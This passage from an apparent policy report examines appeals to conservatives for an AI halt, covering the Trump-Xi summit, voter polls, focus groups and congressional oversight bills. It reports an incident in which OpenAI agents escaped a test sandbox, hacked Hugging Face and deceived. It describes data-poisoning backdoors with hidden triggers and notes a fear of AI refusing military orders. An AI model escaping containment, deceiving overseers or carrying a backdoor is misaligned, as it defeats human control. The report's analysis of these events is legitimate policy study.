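Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wrote *Tech insiders are building bunkers* for the Washington Examiner before Xi's September visit to Washington. He reminded readers that Trump "literally wrote the book on the art of the deal". Xi had recently expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance, so Steinhauser thought Trump should use the visit to secure a strong agreement that would end "reckless competition". He warned that this competition was making humans more likely to lose control of AI.

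Steinhauser gives the same reason as advocates of a halt, but he makes a less specific request, for an end to reckless competition. Two governments could do that by banning superintelligence, or by agreeing on safety tests and continuing at nearly the same speed. His request allows either, and he has declined to endorse a ban.

Cole Salvador, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, asked for less and praised Trump more. He wrote *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) on 15 May, just after Trump had met Xi in Beijing and said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Salvador cited a favourable poll and quoted the Pope. He warned that China had not been a trusted competitor, but thought America could make sure China complied "without blind trust through technical means of verification". He wrote that Trump would have earned the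 Nobel Peace Prize "for a second time" if he continued to make strong agreements of this kind.

The agreements that Salvador wanted by September would keep powerful models away from terrorists and set standards for acceptable use. Neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence. He praised Trump for trying to stop dangerous AI development, but only development "abroad", and he worried that an agreement might burden American companies. He does not list an uncontrolled American system among the dangers. His article is useful to advocates of a halt because it shows that someone at a think tank close to Trump could defend negotiation and verification in public, but the agreement he defended would restrain almost nobody in America.

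He also gave a favorable account of what had happened in Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found the discussion of AI there surprisingly muted. China announced a dialogue on AI afterwards, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS wrote. Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) was more positive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a planned protocol for keeping models away from "nonstate actors", which the paper considers a significant and neglected result.

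Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, proposed a "Big Beautiful Treaty" in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How*. He thinks Chinese leaders value stability and do not want superintelligence, but fear they may need it to keep up with America. If so, the two countries are in something like an assurance game, and a credible American offer might be enough. But his treaty would set up a joint task force against rogue AI and have both sides pledge to conduct research on self-improving AI safely, which would still permit the research. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) limited its proposal to military AI, modeled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

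The dealmaker appeal removes much of the stigma of talking to Beijing. Trump is hard to dismiss as a naive pacifist, and Republicans who would reject a Democrat's agreement with Xi might accept his. He also seems more willing to negotiate than he sounds. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

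The weakness of the deal-making appeal is that Trump decides what counts as a good deal. On 14 September, a week before Xi arrived, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and went on to call AI risk a hoax, as Nicastro reported. Steinhauser and Salvador had praised Trump's skill to interest him in an agreement, but he concluded that his skill made an agreement unnecessary.

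The summit still gave Trump something to announce. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A safety channel may be valuable in an emergency, but neither it nor a shared term slows any company down. An advocate who has told Trump's supporters that only he can make the deal will find it hard to tell them that this one was too small. One former Trump official doubted that anything larger was available, telling Politico before the summit, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard's *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

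A dealmaker can also trade a concession away. Dugan would negotiate over rogue AI and the terms of Taiwan's exports together. In a column that Jewish World Review republished, Catherine Thorbecke argued against such packages, saying existential risks should not become bargaining chips. If America agreed to a halt in exchange for a concession on another issue, a later dispute over that issue could end the halt.

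Xi would also need a result he could defend at home. Mark Beall, who had told Congress about the two races, met Communist Party advisers and the directors of AI laboratories in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalled telling one of them how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Advocates who promise Republicans that Trump will win the negotiation may be giving Beijing a reason to stay out of it.

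Trump's views also change, and his term ends in January 2029. On 21 May, six days after Salvador's article appeared, he called off a planned AI measure because he did not want to reduce America's advantage, The American Conservative reported. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, but the next president could undo either the executive action Bannon prefers or a personal deal with Xi without persuading Congress.

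## What polls and message tests show

Writers who appeal to conservatives have mostly guessed at what will move them, and pollsters have now tested some of those guesses. Most voters in both parties want the government to restrict AI and don't want companies to build systems they cannot control. Few pollsters have asked about anything like a halt, though, and the agreements with China they ask about are usually much more limited than that.

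### Support for control and support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. It found that 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that AI companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human systems before building any. Agreement was almost the same among Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%). The survey also found that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should ensure it was addressed.

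Those answers suggest that voters already accept much of the loss-of-control argument. But the institute asked them to agree or disagree with bare statements, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no argument against it. The statement about Congress also combines a claim about the risk with a demand for action, so someone who accepted only one had no accurate way to answer. And voters who want an off switch may not want the one Scher and colleagues considered, which would let Beijing shut down American clusters.

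The institute also asked voters to choose between policies. As the question worded it, the ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved it safe (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). The "guardrails" option would require companies to adopt safety and security measures, including some to prevent AI from "evading human control". Under the "no regulation" option, users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. The party figures come from the detailed breakdown published with the results (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

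| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |

Most Republicans prefer a ban on more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated, but fewer than one in five want the ban when guardrails are offered as an alternative. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the result that favors them. The second comparison is closer to the choice Congress faces, because many milder rules have been proposed.

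The same people answered all these questions, so if 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it and 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% of the sample gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because the ban would cover any system more powerful than today's, including one that was better at reading X-rays but still far from superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone might have done better against guardrails, but the institute did not offer that option.

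The guardrails option also included requiring companies to keep AI under control, which was the purpose of the ban. A voter who believes the government can do this has little reason to give up better AI as well. Advocates of a halt think nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, but the voters in this poll did not hear that argument before choosing.

A similar pair of questions about local data centres suggests that opposition to them is firmer than opposition to more powerful AI. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to ones with AI guardrails. In the questions about more powerful AI, support for a ban fell from 63% to 21%.

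### Safety against the lead over China

None of those choices mentioned China, so voters did not have to consider the objection that a ban would let it pull ahead. Other pollsters have put a version of that objection to voters.

Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if America might lose its lead as a result. He does not give the percentage. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it, even when given that warning. A year earlier, the company found majorities in favour of keeping America's lead in AI and of slowing China's progress. Most voters seem to want both safety and the lead, and to choose safety if they can't have both.

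Trump voters are more divided. According to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, 54% of Trump voters who do not identify with his MAGA movement would make sure that AI is safe and well regulated even if China develops it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% wanting to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, took the results to mean that Americans wanted something moderate, telling POLITICO, "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down."

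These results are encouraging for advocates of a halt, because they show that mentioning China does not automatically turn people against safety rules, even among the president's most loyal supporters. But a halt would require a larger sacrifice than the questions described. Someone who accepts that safety rules may slow American companies down has not agreed to a halt, and losing a lead in AI sounds much less serious than letting China build superintelligence alone.

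The questions also don't mention that China would stop too, which is the main thing advocates of a mutual halt are offering. They measure how many people would still want safety if the China objection were correct. Advocates who expect to bind China would hope for more support than the questions found, but they should probably expect less if they can't explain how they would bind it.

Two other surveys are often useful to the other side. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated how concerned they would be if China led at 6 or higher. RAND's answer to whether the public shared the administration's view that America must win the competition was "a resounding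 yes".

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A rating of 6 is just above the middle of the scale, and the question involved no trade-off. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered answers in words rather than numbers and found weaker support. In its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for America to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely to call it extremely or very important (54%) than Democrats and people who lean Democratic (34%). Pew did not ask about a trade-off either.

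Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while only 12% think America is ahead. The estimates given earlier suggest the opposite. A voter who thinks China is ahead could see a mutual halt as a way to stop the leading country, or could want America to hurry. Pew's questions don't show which reaction is more common.

In February and March, pollsters at the University of Pennsylvania asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China" over the next ten years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 43% expected a negative impact and 5% a positive one. Republicans were about as pessimistic, at 40% to 4%. It is unclear whether respondents meant that America would do worse or that the competition would become nastier, but few seem to have accepted the administration's promise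 that AI is how America will win.

### Deals that Republicans support

In a poll of 750 Republican voters, 77% said they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9% were opposed, and 14% were not sure. Morning Consult conducted the poll from 8 to 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had just asked the White House to require testing of the most advanced models.

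The wording explains a lot of that enthusiasm. The question in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) opened with a scenario in which Trump was in talks with China and could "force them to agree to American rules". It gave three examples of what the agreement would do: terrorists would be unable to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, AI would never control nuclear weapons, and "America, not China," would set the global standard.

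This agreement would not stop an American company from building superintelligence. It places no burden on the United States, and the question included no argument against it, so a Republican who put winning the race above everything else could still say yes.

Cole Salvador of the America First Policy Institute almost certainly used this poll as evidence of what the public wants. He did not name it, but his figures and quoted wording match, and his article appeared on 15 May, the day after The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported the poll's release. Salvador wrote that the guardrails Trump was seeking were "overwhelmingly popular among Americans" and that 77% "of those surveyed" supported a deal, but he did not mention that everyone surveyed was Republican. He also quoted the part of the question about terrorists and left out the part about forcing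 China to accept American rules. The sponsor's announcement, Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, accurately reported who took part, but it too described the proposal simply as negotiating a set of rules with China.

Republicans are much less enthusiastic about international cooperation when the question is worded less favourably to it. A week after the Morning Consult interviews, Fox News had one Democratic and one Republican polling firm survey 1,002 registered voters. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

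The AI Policy Institute's June question fell in between. It described shared safety standards with other countries, then presented supporters' case for "coordinating with allies" and opponents' case, including the warning that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the idea and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it.

| Poll | Republicans in favour | Proposal | Argument against it |
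|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 8–10 May | 77% | Trump makes China accept American rules on AI | None |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 49% | Shared safety standards with other countries | Slower progress, foreign influence and an unrestricted China |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | About 40% | Coordinating with other countries | The alternative is to act independently |

Talk of American strength may win Republicans over and talk of cooperation may lose them, but the table doesn't prove it. The first question also named Trump, promised protection from terrorists and left out opposing arguments, and any of these could have raised the figure. The samples differ too, as does China's role. China is a party to the first agreement, but in the AI Policy Institute's question it appears only as a country that might ignore the rules. None of the questions describes a mutual halt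 with inspections, which would impose the same limits on America as on China.

Republicans support denying technology to rivals more than Democrats do. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries. The institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports a similar result for the AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills now attached to the defence bill, with 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats in favour.

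The 11-point gap between the parties on export controls is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The smaller gap on international standards, 55% of Democrats to 49% of Republicans, may be chance. The threshold for ruling chance unlikely is roughly 10 points, based on scaling the institute's 4.2-point margin of error for the full sample to party groups of about 350 people each.

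### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

Engagious, a research company, has used dial tests to measure how small groups respond to arguments about AI risk. Participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August, both with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The summary does not give the number of participants or name a client.

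In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a problem for the campaign for a halt, which relies heavily on the argument that even the people building AI are afraid of it. Conservatives who distrust technology executives may also distrust their predictions of disaster.

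Between the rounds, details came out about the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. In this account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect, and that both conservatives and liberals stopped dismissing warnings about loss of control as scaremongering.

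For the security argument, the incident has an advantage over most other examples because the system was American. An audience that hears about Chinese hackers can conclude that America needs better defences and a bigger lead, but that conclusion is harder to draw from an American company's failure to contain its own model. The incident also avoids a problem with Andrea Miotti's example of a model breaking into classified systems, where the model could have been following its operators' orders.

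But it supports only part of the case. A sceptic can accept every detail and still point out that people found out what had happened and the world carried on. The case also needs to explain why people might not get a second chance with a more capable system.

Engagious tested a script with six requests, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a kill switch and stronger export controls on chips. It did not test a halt. In the first round, people supported the measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Advocates of guardrails may therefore not need to warn of catastrophe, but advocates of a halt do, since it would be hard to justify stopping superintelligence by pointing to electricity bills or children's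 schoolwork.

Without much prompting, some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Engagious adds that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is the best direct evidence that a conservative can raise the China objection and take it as a reason to bind China rather than a reason to race. But it comes from some members of a few small groups, and "most" could mean four people. Focus groups can't show how many voters think the same way, though they are good for finding out what people say in their own words.

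The two rounds also can't show that the Hugging Face story caused the change, because Engagious rewrote other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident had also been in the news. Engagious is probably right that a real event persuades people better than a prediction, but to be sure, it would have needed to assign the two scripts at random to the same kind of audience.

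### The experiment nobody has published

The central claim about reframing is that more Americans, or at least more Republicans, would support a halt presented as protecting America than one presented as cooperating with China. No published randomised study appears to have tested this claim.

The closest test is an experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). The researchers told all participants that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and gave some of them, chosen at random, a short news article as well. One version quoted a National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

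Everyone then rated the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. They also rated the statement that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The articles made little difference, except for the war warning with the Musk quotation, which reduced agreement with the statement on military investment by 27%. The appeal to common humanity contained the same warning but did not have that effect. This is slight evidence for warning of danger without appealing to humanity, but the two articles also quoted different men. Musk may have been a better messenger then than he was with the conservatives in Engagious's first round.

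The experiment is more useful as a measure of people's existing views. Americans weakly agreed with both statements on average, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05). Many voters would probably see no contradiction in Mark Beall's advice to compete with China commercially while negotiating over superintelligence, though a strategist might find it strained. They might also sincerely support both a halt and the next programme to beat China.

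A newer experiment varied the policy instead of the message. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

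Safety mattered most to people across all seven countries, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans clearly preferred safety, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. On this evidence, describing a safety rule as international neither raises nor lowers support for it among Americans as a whole. But the Fox News poll suggests that an average near zero could hide opposite preferences among Democrats and Republicans.

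Lundgren and Tallberg also surveyed 2,036 people in China, who preferred national rules. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, and they show no sign of public pressure on it to join an international halt.

A pollster could easily test the reframing claim by describing the same halt, with the same limits and inspections, to everyone. A random third would read that it protected Americans from systems nobody could control, another third would read that it was a joint effort with China against a shared danger, and the rest would read no argument. Everyone would then hear that China might cheat and that Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres, before choosing between the halt, guardrails and racing ahead. Without these objections and alternatives, the test would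 only show which description people found more appealing.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two wordings at the usual 5% significance level, a pollster needs about 1,570 people for each wording. That is more than the AI Policy Institute's entire sample, and Republicans, the audience that matters most, made up only a third of it. The institute mentions using split samples in its June survey, but about 1,000 people answered each question discussed here, so it did not randomly vary the wording of those questions.

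### Sponsors and shallow opinions

Many of the most quotable figures come from organisations that want AI regulated. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the petition for a prohibition, polled Republican voters in May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block any that threatened national security. A sponsor can get results like these without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, their order and the alternatives, and can decide what to publish.

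Other pollsters have found the same broad preference, so the sponsors did not invent it. The Fox News poll found that 80% of voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey of 1,320 adults, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. These surveys also have better samples, because Fox News drew names at random from a national voter file and Annenberg used a panel built on random selection, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up to take surveys online. The institute weighted its answers to resemble the electorate. Weighting can correct for having too few old people or Trump voters, but it can't fully correct for the fact that people who join online panels may feel differently about technology. The institute says that YouGov got similar results when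 it repeated some of the questions in 2023.

The independent polls show that people want more regulation, but they do not confirm support for a halt, because wanting more regulation is compatible with almost every policy except leaving the companies alone.

Most voters also give the subject little thought unless asked. The Argument, a magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. In the invented example used earlier, anyone who thought disaster likely should have wanted a halt more than almost anything else. These voters may not mean "likely" in that sense, or may think nothing can be done.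 Either way, a member of Congress who ignores their views on AI probably won't lose their votes.

Public opinion on AI could change quickly. Between Annenberg's two surveys, four months apart, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and among Republicans it rose from 39% to 54%. Views on whether the government had done too little about AI hardly changed, perhaps because data centres are being built where people can see them. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that it would take a crisis to make other AI issues matter as much to voters.

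## How members of Congress have responded

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so a member of Congress can warn about superintelligence and then do nothing about it. A fair test of the security argument must therefore look at what members have been willing to commit to. The easiest step is to repeat the language of control and catastrophe, and the hardest is to pass a law. In between, in increasing order of difficulty, members can ask witnesses about the risk, which takes up some hearing time; sponsor a bill to oversee AI companies, which annoys a rich industry; or sponsor a halt, which requires answering the China objection in public.

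By early December 2026, members of both parties had asked about loss of control and sponsored oversight bills, and two progressives had proposed a halt, but Congress had passed none of their bills. The chip controls proposed for the annual defence bill were closer to becoming law, and they would restrict China rather than American developers.

### What the China committee asked in June 2025

Mark Beall described his two races to a committee that exists to compete with the Chinese Communist Party, so it was a good place to test whether the argument would hold up in a hostile setting. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected the most striking reactions.

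Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to repeating the whole case. She called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. She then asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. That question matters most for a halt because it allows that an American company could be the source of the danger. She raised it at the end of her time, and nobody got to answer, according to thezvi's member-by-member account of the hearing.

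Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But he also worried that losing the race could set off a global crisis, and he asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Anthropic's Jack Clark thought they were not, and compared safe AI to cars that sell better because they have airbags. Johnson was sceptical and turned to Thomas Mahnken, the third witness, who thought that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down.

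Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. He asked which line China must not be allowed to cross, and Beall named automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments start sabotaging each other's projects at roughly that point. Moran asked only about China, though American companies were closer to automating AI research.

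Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what America's adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". Such an agreement would normally bind America too. Moulton was already presenting a mutual limit as a restraint on the other side, as advocates of reframing recommend. Beall began his answer with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and time ran out as he got to superintelligence.

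Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. As thezvi pointed out, nobody knows how to ensure either. Strict enforcement would amount to a ban on releasing such systems for now, but Krishnamoorthi presented the requirement as common sense rather than a ban.

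Other members took superintelligence just as seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and in the Biden administration. According to thezvi, most of the hearing was about beating China.

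Several members could restate the argument, and some were frightened by it, but it was much less clear what their fear led them to do.

### Theft and "our own destruction" in April 2026

Ten months later, on 16 April, Mahmood (2026) testified to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, where Cole Salvador also works. His testimony, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, described how Chinese companies use fraudulent accounts to ask American developers' models huge numbers of questions, then train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had counted over 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Mahmood also warned of spies among laboratory staff and of hackers who could steal a finished model outright.

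Part of Mahmood's testimony was about models that misbehave. An attacker can plant text on public websites that an AI company later uses for training, so that the finished model does something harmful when a hidden trigger appears in its input. In one experiment, as few as 250 planted documents were enough. An American company could lose control of its own model this way, but in Mahmood's account Chinese intelligence would be responsible. A member who accepted all of this would probably ask for better security at American laboratories, which is a step short of asking whether those laboratories should be building the system at all.

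The same day, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with members of both parties on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, said he recognised that AI was not going away, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that America, in running the AI race, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

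The question was almost ideal for advocates of a halt, especially coming from a conservative. Beall was on the panel, but the account reports only his warning that Congress risked the country's competitive edge if it did not act on key national security concerns. He may have said more, but only this argument about winning reached the public. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered more directly that he did not think AI was "going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

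Beall's emphasis on competitive edge has a drawback. Members of Congress already hear that argument from almost everyone who testifies on AI, and a member who has just asked about destruction is already paying attention, so he does not need an argument that might get him to listen.

Other members at the roundtable had different concerns. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on constituents. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. That is also a fear of losing control, but the remedy would be to make weapons more obedient. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would adopt any sensible guardrails.

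### An attempt to score every member

Hearings over-represent members who like to talk about AI. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, zroe1 (2026) tried to cover all of Congress by spending a few hundred dollars on AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, how much they worried about existential risk and how focused they were on competition with China. zroe1 plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

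Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who had were not noticeably to the left or the right. Concern about existential risk divided by party only at the extremes. Both parties were "fixated" on China, according to zroe1. If this is right, advocates need not rule out either party, but they should expect the China objection from both.

The analysis is a rough guide at best, and zroe1 acknowledges that it is subjective and noisy and that AI wrote much of the code. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the charts leave them out. Those members may have no views on AI, or may have expressed them where a search would not find them. Noise could also have produced the result about party, because a lot of random error in a model's scores would make a real difference between Democrats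 and Republicans look smaller than it is.

It also predates several of the bills below. zroe1 published it in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and those bills followed that incident.

### Bills to oversee the companies

Members who went further than questions have mostly sponsored oversight. They have usually done so in pairs, with one sponsor from each party.

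| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make developers take part in federal evaluation and bar deployment if they do not | Sent to Senate committee, September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let the government order a shutdown | In House committee, late November 2026 |
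| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Set federal rules for leading developers and override some state ones | Introduced; Trahan outlined changes in November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled September 2026 |

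The bill by Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to supply code, training data and models on request. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying and sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The bill-tracking site LegisTrack reports that Congress would also consider national intervention if AI approached superintelligence.

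The bill would give the government real power over American companies, since a developer that refused to take part in the evaluations would be fined whether or not it had deployed anything. But the bill would provide oversight rather than a halt. Its prohibition covers deployment, not training, so a developer that cooperated with the evaluators could keep training more capable systems.

The bill had sat in the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year when its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 asking for a vote. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that AI agents could wreak havoc on American computer systems. Their argument is close to the loss-of-control argument and needs no agreement with Beijing. They did not get a vote in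 the weeks that followed. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess and said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

Security language can also be used to support adopting advanced AI. A Senate bill from July 2025, which LegisTrack also summarises, would have the Pentagon set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence. The committee would study the technology's development and the threats it posed, and draw up a strategy for adopting it. The bill's sponsors plainly took very capable AI seriously and wanted the armed forces to be ready to use it.

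Moran, who had earlier asked about automated research, introduced the kill-switch bill with Ted Lieu on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition is broader than the loss of control that advocates of a halt fear, because it could cover a model that is still easy to switch off.

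The bill is narrow in other ways. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that it applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out a model released this year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out, so the bill as introduced would apparently not have covered the incident that prompted it.

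A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more than that each day.

The kill-switch bill is probably the most popular choice among members who have heard the loss-of-control argument and want to act on it. It is simple, Republicans can support it, and it resembles the off switch that voters liked in polls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI both praised it. But the argument for a halt is that a switch might not work on a superintelligence, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Moran, does not accept that a halt is needed. He said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

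Even this modest bill has drawn conservative suspicion of government power. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) objected that it would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". Advocates of a halt should expect the same objection to any law that gives officials broader power to shut down AI.

As of late November, the kill-switch bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, and he will help set the House's agenda when Democrats take control in January. According to Solender, he had already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to the party's leaders.

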